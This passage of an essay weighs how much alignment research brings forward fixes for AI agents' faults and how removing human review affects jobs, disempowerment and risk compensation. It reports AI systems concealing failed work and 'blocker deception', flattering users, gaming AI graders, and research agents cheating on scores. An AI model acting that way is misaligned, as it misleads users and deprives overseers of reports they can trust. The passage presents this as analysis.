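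In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that within a year the faults he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would be virtually gone. Both forecasts assume that people will still be pushing AI close to its limits. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. He doubts that commercial incentives are enough to fix faults on such tasks, and thinks it plausible that companies will neglect even faults that cost them money.

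Eight months later, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September model, advertises better judgement about ambiguous instructions. The model is supposed to fill in routine gaps, ask when the answer could change the outcome, and wait for the user before consequential decisions. OpenAI evidently thinks customers will pay for this. But the November update seems to have been a step back. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often in OpenAI's own tests, but does not say what it was compared with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, and that most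 users' feedback has been negative.

OpenAI knew of such problems when it released the model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published at the same time, has a section on "blocker deception", and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that making the models nice to work with would be a priority for upcoming releases. OpenAI therefore has an incentive to fix these faults, but it competes with the incentive to release a more intelligent model now. Alignment researchers inside a company may bring a fix forward by persuading it to prioritize the fix one release earlier. Two months separated GPT-6 Astra from its successor, so the fix would arrive a few months sooner at most.

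### When customers prefer the fault

Sometimes commercial incentives make a fault worse. Users' thumbs-up ratings helped cause the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. In the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings earns more by leaving the fault in place. Alignment research could produce a fix for flattery years sooner, or one that companies would never have pursued.

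However, fixing chatbots' everyday flattery would replace few human reviewers, because few people review everyday conversations. Nobody is paid to check what a chatbot tells someone about a quarrel with a sister, for example. Human advisers might lose some clients to a franker chatbot, but that would not end any human review of chatbot answers.

At the claims desk, the handler uses the agent but the insurer pays for it. The handler may enjoy drafts that confirm a hunch about a dodgy claimant, while the insurer bears the cost when the claimant appeals and wins. If the insurer can measure the slant, its vendor has a good reason to remove it. If not, the vendor may do best by selling the agent that handlers rate most highly. (An insurer may even profit from wrongful refusals that customers never contest, in which case it has no wish to measure them.)

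Vendors have less reason to fix a fault that customers cannot see, but fixing it also has less effect on jobs. An insurer that cannot detect the fault will not stop its reviews just because someone has quietly removed it. It might stop them if it had a test it trusted, and vendors could then compete on the results. Alignment researchers who publish good tests for sycophancy or overselling may therefore bring automation forward more than those who work on fixes, especially now that AI agents can search for fixes themselves.

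### What AI agents can already fix

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten faults that existing tests can measure. Half of them would matter at a claims desk: sycophancy, deception, claims the source does not support, concealed uncertainty, and chasing a score instead of doing what the user wants. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and checked the scores, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

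The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement each method achieved. If a perfect score is 1, that share is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. They combined three to five tests per fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on one test and none of it on another therefore scored zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

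The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

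The comparison favored the agents. Their score was the best of roughly 150 methods, while the people had one attempt and could not learn from the results, so some of the agents' lead is luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a vendor can afford many attempts.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a model closer to a commercial product, an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. For scale, Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. The result covers only those ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been optimizing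 for that audit.

If a vendor can get this far in a few days, someone working on the same measurable faults will rarely bring the fix forward by more than weeks. Earlier alignment research still helped, because the agents built on it. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach derived from work published in 2023 by Wei and colleagues at Google. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single run, the agents closed 21 per cent of the sycophancy gap, down from 29 per cent. Vendors will keep using the papers already published, whatever alignment researchers do next.

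Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier success on a problem closer to scalable oversight. Nine agents looked for ways to train a model without giving it correct answers to learn from. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers. The agents made this progress because the researchers had the correct answers and could score every attempt.

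Without a good score, the agents are much less dependable. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly and often misunderstood the intent of the task. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues also worry about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that when work is hard to supervise, automated research can look compelling and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

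### Judging work that has no score

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same proposal as better 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

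The test may be unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used little computation and had no web search. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to the question.

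Models do far better when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems from AI research. The models designed experiments, read the results and designed more, while a separate agent wrote the code. To reach the same score as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about 30 times as much.

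Choosing between two written proposals is a different skill from running a series of experiments, so the contrast does not show that companies neglected the first and trained the second. It does fit with *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), which observes that the leading labs are automating more and more capabilities tasks with clear scores, while safety research has too few such tests.

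Weak incentives are only part of the difficulty. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Even a company that wanted an AI with good judgement about such work would struggle to find reliable labels to train it on. An alignment researcher would face the same problem, and would have to overcome it to bring a fix sooner.

### How much sooner, fault by fault

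Alignment research probably does almost nothing to speed up fixes for misread policies or for decisions that change from run to run. Vendors are already paying for more capable models and ordinary engineering, which will deal with these problems.

Alignment research seems likely to bring the fix for overselling in routine work, such as claims processing, a few weeks to a few months sooner. The gain is short because customers notice overselling, vendors can test for it, and agents can search for fixes at $4 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra makes months more likely than weeks, since a company may knowingly release a model that oversells and deal with the complaints later.

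Companies may take somewhat longer to fix bluffing on their own. An insurer would pay for an agent that admits what it doesn't know, but a developer who trains a model to do so can score lower on public benchmarks that reward guessing. Researchers could remove this penalty for every developer at once by changing how those benchmarks award points, which could bring the fix forward by several months, perhaps more. But OpenAI's researchers helped diagnose the problem, so companies are not relying on outsiders to discover it.

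Fixes for slanted drafts should arrive on much the same schedule as fixes for overselling wherever the buyer can measure the slant. Alignment research could bring a fix for flattery years sooner in chatbots whose users enjoy it, but hardly anyone's job consists of checking those chatbots.

The estimate is most uncertain for poor judgement in work that is hard to check. Companies have weaker incentives to fix this and lack good data, so alignment research could produce an advance in scalable oversight or generalization a year or more before they would. The advance would also apply beyond claims desks, to research, strategy and other professional work where people now review AI's output because no test can. But nobody has yet demonstrated such an advance on work that experts cannot agree about, and in much of this work the agents would also have to become more capable before they could work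 unsupervised.

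## What happens to workers, and to human influence, when the checks go?

Suppose the insurer has ten handlers, who spend 60 per cent of their time reviewing drafts and the rest talking to customers. The agent then becomes reliable enough for the insurer to send out half of the drafts without human review, which frees 30 per cent of each handler's day. All ten handlers still have jobs at this point, and employment falls only if the insurer decides to make do with seven.

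The insurer can reduce its number of handlers without dismissing anybody. If one handler in ten leaves each year and none are replaced, about seven in ten remain after three years. The people who lose out are the applicants it would otherwise have hired, and they will probably never learn why there was no vacancy.

### What can save the jobs

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo weigh the work lost to automation against two forces that bring work back. Cheaper production can raise demand, and technology can create new tasks for people.

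Demand has to rise a lot to keep everyone employed. Suppose automation removes a fraction *r* of the labour in each case, labour makes up a share *s* of the price, and the company passes the whole saving on to customers. If sales are proportional to price^(−*ε*), where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, employment ends up at

(1 − *r*) × (1 − *sr*)^(−*ε*)

times its old level. With *r* at 30 per cent, as at the claims desk, the number of cases must grow by 43 per cent to keep all ten handlers busy. If labour is the entire price, the price falls by 30 per cent and an elasticity of 1 is enough. If labour is half the price, the elasticity must be about 2.2. Most of an insurance premium pays for claims, so handlers' wages might be a tenth of it. The premium would then fall by only 3 per cent, and the elasticity would have to be nearly 12. No insurance market responds that strongly, although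 one insurer might win enough customers from its rivals, whose handlers would then have less to do.

New tasks are easiest to see at companies that use agents heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff instead build tools that show what the agents are doing, and they watch over the whole process. Agents still often stop to wait for staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that such waits cause 80 per cent of the delays in the company's Claude sessions.

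Beginners may not get these new tasks. The entry-level share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from nearly 30 per cent to 9 per cent after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). It adds that outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the company's account, which appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. The new tasks may also be temporary, since more dependable agents would need less watching.

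A law that requires a person to decide, like California's rule on refusals of medical treatment, keeps human reviewers in place but doesn't set how many a company needs. If better drafts let a reviewer sign 200 decisions a day instead of 40, the insurer needs a fifth as many reviewers to satisfy the same law.

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. One of the companies deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent, according to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026). Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described a worker losing a job because the company had eliminated it. The hiring cuts were mostly at companies that planned to handle growth without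 adding staff. About a third of the cuts came from jobs that companies left unfilled after someone resigned.

Some of the lost work had been done by other companies' employees. Nine of the 58 cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews. Managers know why they left a post empty, so interviews with them are better evidence of cause than payroll data. But these managers were talking to their own supplier, and a manager who wants to seem modern may attribute a hiring freeze to AI when it had other causes.

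### Driverless taxis

A taxi driver's job is mostly one task, so once a car can safely drive itself, there is little left for the driver to do. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82 per cent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025.

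The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault and, as Waymo explains, uses human crash rates on surface streets. It doesn't cover all driving, since the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare to compare reliably on their own. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three over this distance.

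Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). California's regulator recorded 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, that equals the work of about 3,600 drivers. If rides in the state grew in proportion to the fleet, they would equal the work of about 18,000 drivers by the end of 2027.

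The number of jobs lost is probably smaller than that, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or driven themselves. Many ride-hailing drivers also work part-time, so tens of thousands of them may wait longer and get fewer fares without anybody losing a job outright. To measure the loss, someone would have to compare the change in drivers' earnings after Waymo arrived in a city with the change over the same period in similar cities without Waymo.

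Robotaxis also create some jobs. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions that Waymo needs remote operators as it expands. But removing drivers saves money only if each operator can look after many cars, so these jobs can replace just a small share of the driving jobs.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved 1,357 AI medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Yet the number of radiologists kept growing. It rose by 12 per cent between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, and a workforce study cited by WFTV counted about 37,500 in 2025. The US government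 expects employment in the field to grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

Demand explains much of this, as the population is ageing and doctors are ordering more scans. AI may even add to radiologists' workload by increasing the number of images and creating new oversight tasks, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Slashdot's *AI Led To an Increase In Radiologists, Not a Decrease*. Productivity gains have also been mixed. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares medical AI to self-driving cars around 2010, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

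The number of radiologists per 100,000 people barely moved, staying between 11.1 and 11.5, and it depends heavily on how many doctors hospitals train. Training posts grew by 33 per cent over the same period, so we can't conclude that AI created these jobs. Because there are too few people to read the waiting scans, any time AI saves goes into clearing the backlog.

Radiology is also a weak test of what happens when the checks go, because hospitals have mostly kept them. The typical tool marks a suspicious spot or moves an urgent scan up the queue, and a radiologist still reads the image and signs the report. Radiology shows that good tools can coexist with more jobs while a person remains responsible for each result. It provides little evidence about what would happen if a hospital let software clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists there would still perform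 procedures and advise colleagues, whereas a taxi driver has little work besides driving.

### Call centres

Many companies now let chatbots answer customers without a person in between. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, estimates that global call center employment is 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Employment fell from a year earlier in only the last eight of the 70 quarters since 2009 in the firm's data, and the latest decline is the steepest.

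Meanwhile, contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of such services, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is compatible with the global decline, because the Philippine figure covers one country and includes back-office work, and the decline began in high-income countries, which may have moved some of their work to cheaper ones. But relocation alone cannot explain the global decline, because it doesn't reduce the total number of jobs.

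AI could be the cause, but so could other changes that affected call centres. The strongest evidence for AI in Revelio's data comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre employment followed the same trend as other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slowdown would have hit both. But a change that affected only call centres, such as better self-service websites or the end of a pandemic boom in calls, could produce the same pattern as chatbots.

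Sources disagree about whether cheaper service creates more demand. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a fixed number of calls to answer, each costing $2 to $10 for a person to handle and pennies for an AI agent. It says companies had not yet automated these calls because the technology was not good enough, which is nearly identical to the argument's claim about reliability. On this view, the jobs will last only until the errors are fixed. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026), for an article on offshore call centres, that AI could help workers abroad by removing language barriers. When eBay began translating listings automatically, exports rose by 17.5 per cent.

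Both may be right, because the Philippines can win calls from other countries even if the worldwide total doesn't grow. But when the number of calls is fixed, even AI that only assists workers reduces employment. A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems support workers resolved an hour by 15 per cent, which means the same number of problems takes 13 per cent fewer hours.

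Workers who leave call centres seldom move up. Revelio found that only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs in the middle-income countries it studied moved into technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Young workers

Hiring cuts should show up first among people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in ADP payroll records, which cover 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and split them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the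 other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economy as a whole shows no widespread displacement. The gap for young workers comes mainly from less hiring, not more departures. It appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

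Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, which supports AI as an explanation. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Even if AI caused the whole gap, we could not use these data to separate the effect of more reliable AI from that of cheaper or more capable AI, so we could not work out how much any kind of research contributed.

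Unemployment figures are less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared recent US graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 relative to either group, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to get an office job and works in a café is still employed. Unemployment stays the same while the exposed occupation shrinks and the worker loses pay and training.

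Training matters because reviewing is often how beginners learn. If the insurer stops hiring junior handlers, it saves money now, but in ten years it may have nobody experienced enough to judge the flooded-house claims that the agent cannot handle. Neely cites a company from the Anthropic interviews that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could query the data themselves with AI.

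### Does AI replace tasks or assist with them?

The payroll study's link to automation depends on how Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation was slightly more common in February than in earlier samples. On its own, that would suggest AI is moving towards helping people.

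But many users have moved from chat to agents. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more of the same task. For example, a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap remains when the products run on the same model, so delegation depends on how a company packages a model as well as on how good the model is.

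These figures measure how people ask for work, but they don't show what happens to the result. Someone who delegates a whole blog post may still check every word before publishing it. Someone who works closely with Claude may get twice as much done, and their employer may then need half as many people.

### When institutions stop needing people

Some researchers worry less about jobs than about the influence that comes with them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Companies have to offer wages that workers will accept. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI did the work, that reason would weaken. People would still have votes and property, but withholding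 their labour would no longer give them leverage. Losses in one area would then spread to others, for instance if companies that had replaced their workers used their wealth to influence governments that no longer relied on workers' taxes.

This can happen without any AI disobeying anyone. An insurer that replaces its handlers gets what it wanted, and so does every other company that does the same. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any single dramatic advance in AI, and that the eventual loss of influence could amount to an existential catastrophe. On their account, making AI obedient does not prevent that loss. It could even speed it up, because an institution can only do without people if it can rely on the AI that replaces them.

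Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize or abuse power. In August 1991, for example, the Soviet special forces unit Alpha declined to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, and the coup collapsed. Davidson and his coauthors argue that AI systems loyal to a few leaders would remove this obstacle. Human handlers at the claims desk provide a small version of the same protection. If a manager tells ten handlers to refuse valid claims, one may object, resign or call a journalist, but an agent that does what its operator intends would refuse the claims.

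Staff often go along with abuses, so it is uncertain how much protection they provide. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used averaged income data to demand money from several hundred thousand welfare recipients, after removing much of the human checking that used to precede such demands. Some staff warned their managers, but the scheme ran for years before the government conceded that it was unlawful. Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Such an AI would be more dependable than a frightened employee, but only as long as nobody with access retrained it.

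*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment, pointing out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption matters because AI depends on chip factories, power grids, investors and customers. If displacing workers lowered incomes or caused political unrest, progress might slow well before people had lost control. But that would be a painful way to avoid disempowerment, and it would not help if the decline were comfortable enough that few people protested.

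Another objection is that people could use obedient AI to defend themselves. An AI adviser could warn voters that they were losing influence and help them organise while they still had the votes to change course. The objection is strongest if good advisers are cheap and work for their users. It is weaker if, for example, an insurer has a better adviser than the person making a claim, or if the warning comes after the government has stopped depending on its voters. Oil states are comparable, though imperfectly, because their governments also have less need of citizens' labour and taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and is still one.

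### The case for automating quickly

Keeping people in the loop has drawbacks too, and they are unusually easy to see with driverless taxis. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer crashes with injuries per million miles than with human drivers. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year, replacing eight of them with driverless cars prevents about one such crash a year. This estimate favors driverless cars by assuming that each of their miles replaces one driven by a human, when Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. It also uses drivers in general as the comparison, and professional drivers may be safer. Still, delaying driverless cars to protect jobs means accepting some extra injuries.

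The same applies wherever AI becomes more accurate than the people who check it. A tired handler misses errors and sometimes overrules a correct draft. Once the agent is accurate enough, human review may add more mistakes than it removes, while also making customers wait longer.

Automation also makes society richer. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* draws on a model by Korinek and colleagues to explore how AI might affect the US economy by 2030. In scenarios where growth rises to as much as twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range, and wages hold steady or rise. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only when growth is faster than anything in history, and society is then far wealthier and could afford to compensate them. These results depend on what the model's users assume about AI's abilities and how widely companies adopt it.

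Much of the work that would disappear, such as comparing invoices with policy exclusions, is also dull. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June report, their hopes for the next decade centred on AI that takes over drudgery, leaves meaningful work to people and spreads the gains widely. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, while early-career respondents were the most worried about losing their jobs. The sample is biased in AI's favour, however, because computer and mathematical workers made up about 30 per cent of it, compared with 4 per cent of US employment.

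Acemoglu and Restrepo offer a reply to the argument from output. They call some automation "so-so" because it is just good enough to replace workers but hardly raises productivity, so it creates little new wealth or demand to make up for the lost jobs. Dropping reviews at the claims desk as soon as it pays would fit this description. In the earlier example, the insurer eliminated $10 of paid work a case to save $2. If the agent later improved until it made hardly any errors, the insurer would save nearly the whole $10, and customers would be no worse off than before. The reviewers therefore lose their work before the benefits of automation have grown.

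Relief from drudgery also depends on who gets the time that AI saves. In the company interviews, 55 per cent of the AI uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19 per cent cut its costs, according to Huxiu. Employees benefited directly in 7 per cent and got more rest in only 1 per cent. One executive found that staff would not disclose the ten hours a week that AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

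## Can safer AI lead to more total harm?

If an insurer's AI agent settles 1,000 claims without human review and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, it makes 50 mistakes. If the vendor then cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, the insurer may trust the agent with 10,000 claims, and it will make 100 mistakes. Total harm is the number of uses times the average harm per use, so it rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than harm per use falls. Here, use grew tenfold while the error rate fell only fivefold. *Risk compensation* means using something more dangerously because it has become safer. It can cancel some or all of a safety improvement, or even make total harm higher than before.

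However, handlers also made mistakes on the other 9,000 claims before the agent took them over. If they got 2 per cent wrong, they made 180 mistakes on top of the agent's 50, so the total fell from 230 to 100. It would have risen only if the handlers had got fewer than about 0.56 per cent of those claims wrong. Similarly, if Waymo's driverless taxis drove ten times as far at the same crash rate, they would have about 1,850 crashes with injuries instead of 185, but by Waymo's estimate human drivers would have had about 10,250 over the same distance. There is no such reduction in harm when AI creates a new danger, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

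### A model with one developer

Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, models a single AI lab that responds to other people's safety work. First, people outside the lab choose an amount of safety work, *S*. The lab then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable a system it deploys and how widely. The system either causes an existential catastrophe, which is worth 0 to the lab, or turns out safe, which is worth *C* + *k*. The constant *k* is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), so the lab chooses *C* to maximise

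e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

Each small increase in capability raises the lab's payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The lab adds capability until the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, or deploys nothing if *S* is less than *k*. When it does deploy, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)), which falls as safety work increases if *k* is positive.

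The table shows the results when *k* is 1. In the last two columns, the lab gains nothing from raising *C* above 3, perhaps because customers have no use for more.

| Safety work *S* | *C* without a ceiling | Chance of survival | *C* with a ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
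| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the lab raises *C* from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 47 per cent. If the lab had left *C* at 1, the chance would have risen to 78 per cent. If *k* is zero, the chance is 37 per cent however much safety work people do. More safety work improves the chance of survival at every level only if *k* is negative, meaning the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

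With a ceiling, safety work does harm at first and then helps. Trammell thinks this pattern is typical and compares it to flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once people flew regularly, further improvements made flying much safer, because passengers gain little from a more reckless flight. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* puts the modern rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights.

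The danger of more than full compensation therefore depends on whether safety concerns are already holding the lab back substantially. A lab already going as fast as it can cannot respond to a safety improvement by going faster. In 2024 Trammell thought safety concerns were not yet holding AI labs back much, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expects compensation usually to be partial, in part because it takes time and risk is lower until the lab adjusts. A lab may also do less safety work of its own when outsiders do more, a possible loss that his simplest model leaves out.

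### When the developer's gain is society's loss

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the lab's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, because the lab values the extra capability more than the lost safety. If everyone shared the lab's values and it judged the risk correctly, everyone would approve of this trade. The trade is bad only if the lab misjudges the risk or leaves harm to other people out of its payoff.

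Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe what happens when a developer ignores harm to others in deciding whether to release a model. If the model would earn the developer $1 billion and a disaster would cost the developer $5 billion, the developer gains on average from releasing it when the chance of a disaster is below 20 per cent. If the release is worth $2 billion to society as a whole and a disaster would cost society $50 billion, society gains on average only when the chance is below 4 per cent. Guest and colleagues call the range between 4 and 20 per cent a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it but not safe enough for society to gain.

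Alignment research that cuts the risk from 25 to 10 per cent leads the developer to release the model, and society loses $3 billion on average. If the research continues and cuts the risk to 2 per cent, society gains $1 billion. Guest and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise before release, because training a sufficiently capable model may itself be dangerous.

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that labs and their critics disagree mostly about facts, chiefly how likely a catastrophe is. The commenter doubted that lab leaders and outside safety researchers weigh capability against safety in noticeably different ways, since many of the researchers also expect enormous benefits from AI. Trammell replied that he thinks preferences differ too, for instance because some people care mostly about the next few decades and others about the distant future. He added that a lab that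 underestimates the risk by a constant factor would still respond to safety work in much the same way.

The objection bears more on which remedies would help than on whether compensation occurs. Better evidence about other people's losses might change the behavior of a developer that is honestly mistaken about them, but not of one that ignores them. Another commenter argued that much technical safety work already provides such evidence and helps developers agree on how large the risks are. That agreement is valuable in a race because the developer who worries least is the most likely to press ahead.

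### Competing developers

Robert Trager and four co-authors developed the *safety-performance tradeoff model* for firms competing to build a risky technology. Each firm can build a safer system or a higher-performing one. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets firms choose a higher level to beat their rivals. This competition can erase the whole benefit of the breakthrough, according to Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring the model.

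In a simplified race, two firms each choose a level of performance, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same rule in a related model. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−total performance/*S*), where *S* is the level of safety, and a disaster leaves both firms with nothing. Each firm then chooses a performance of *S*/2, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 37 per cent whatever *S* is. If neither firm's performance can exceed 5, however, safety improvements raise that chance once *S* passes 10, to 61 per cent when *S* is 20 and 78 per cent when it is 40.

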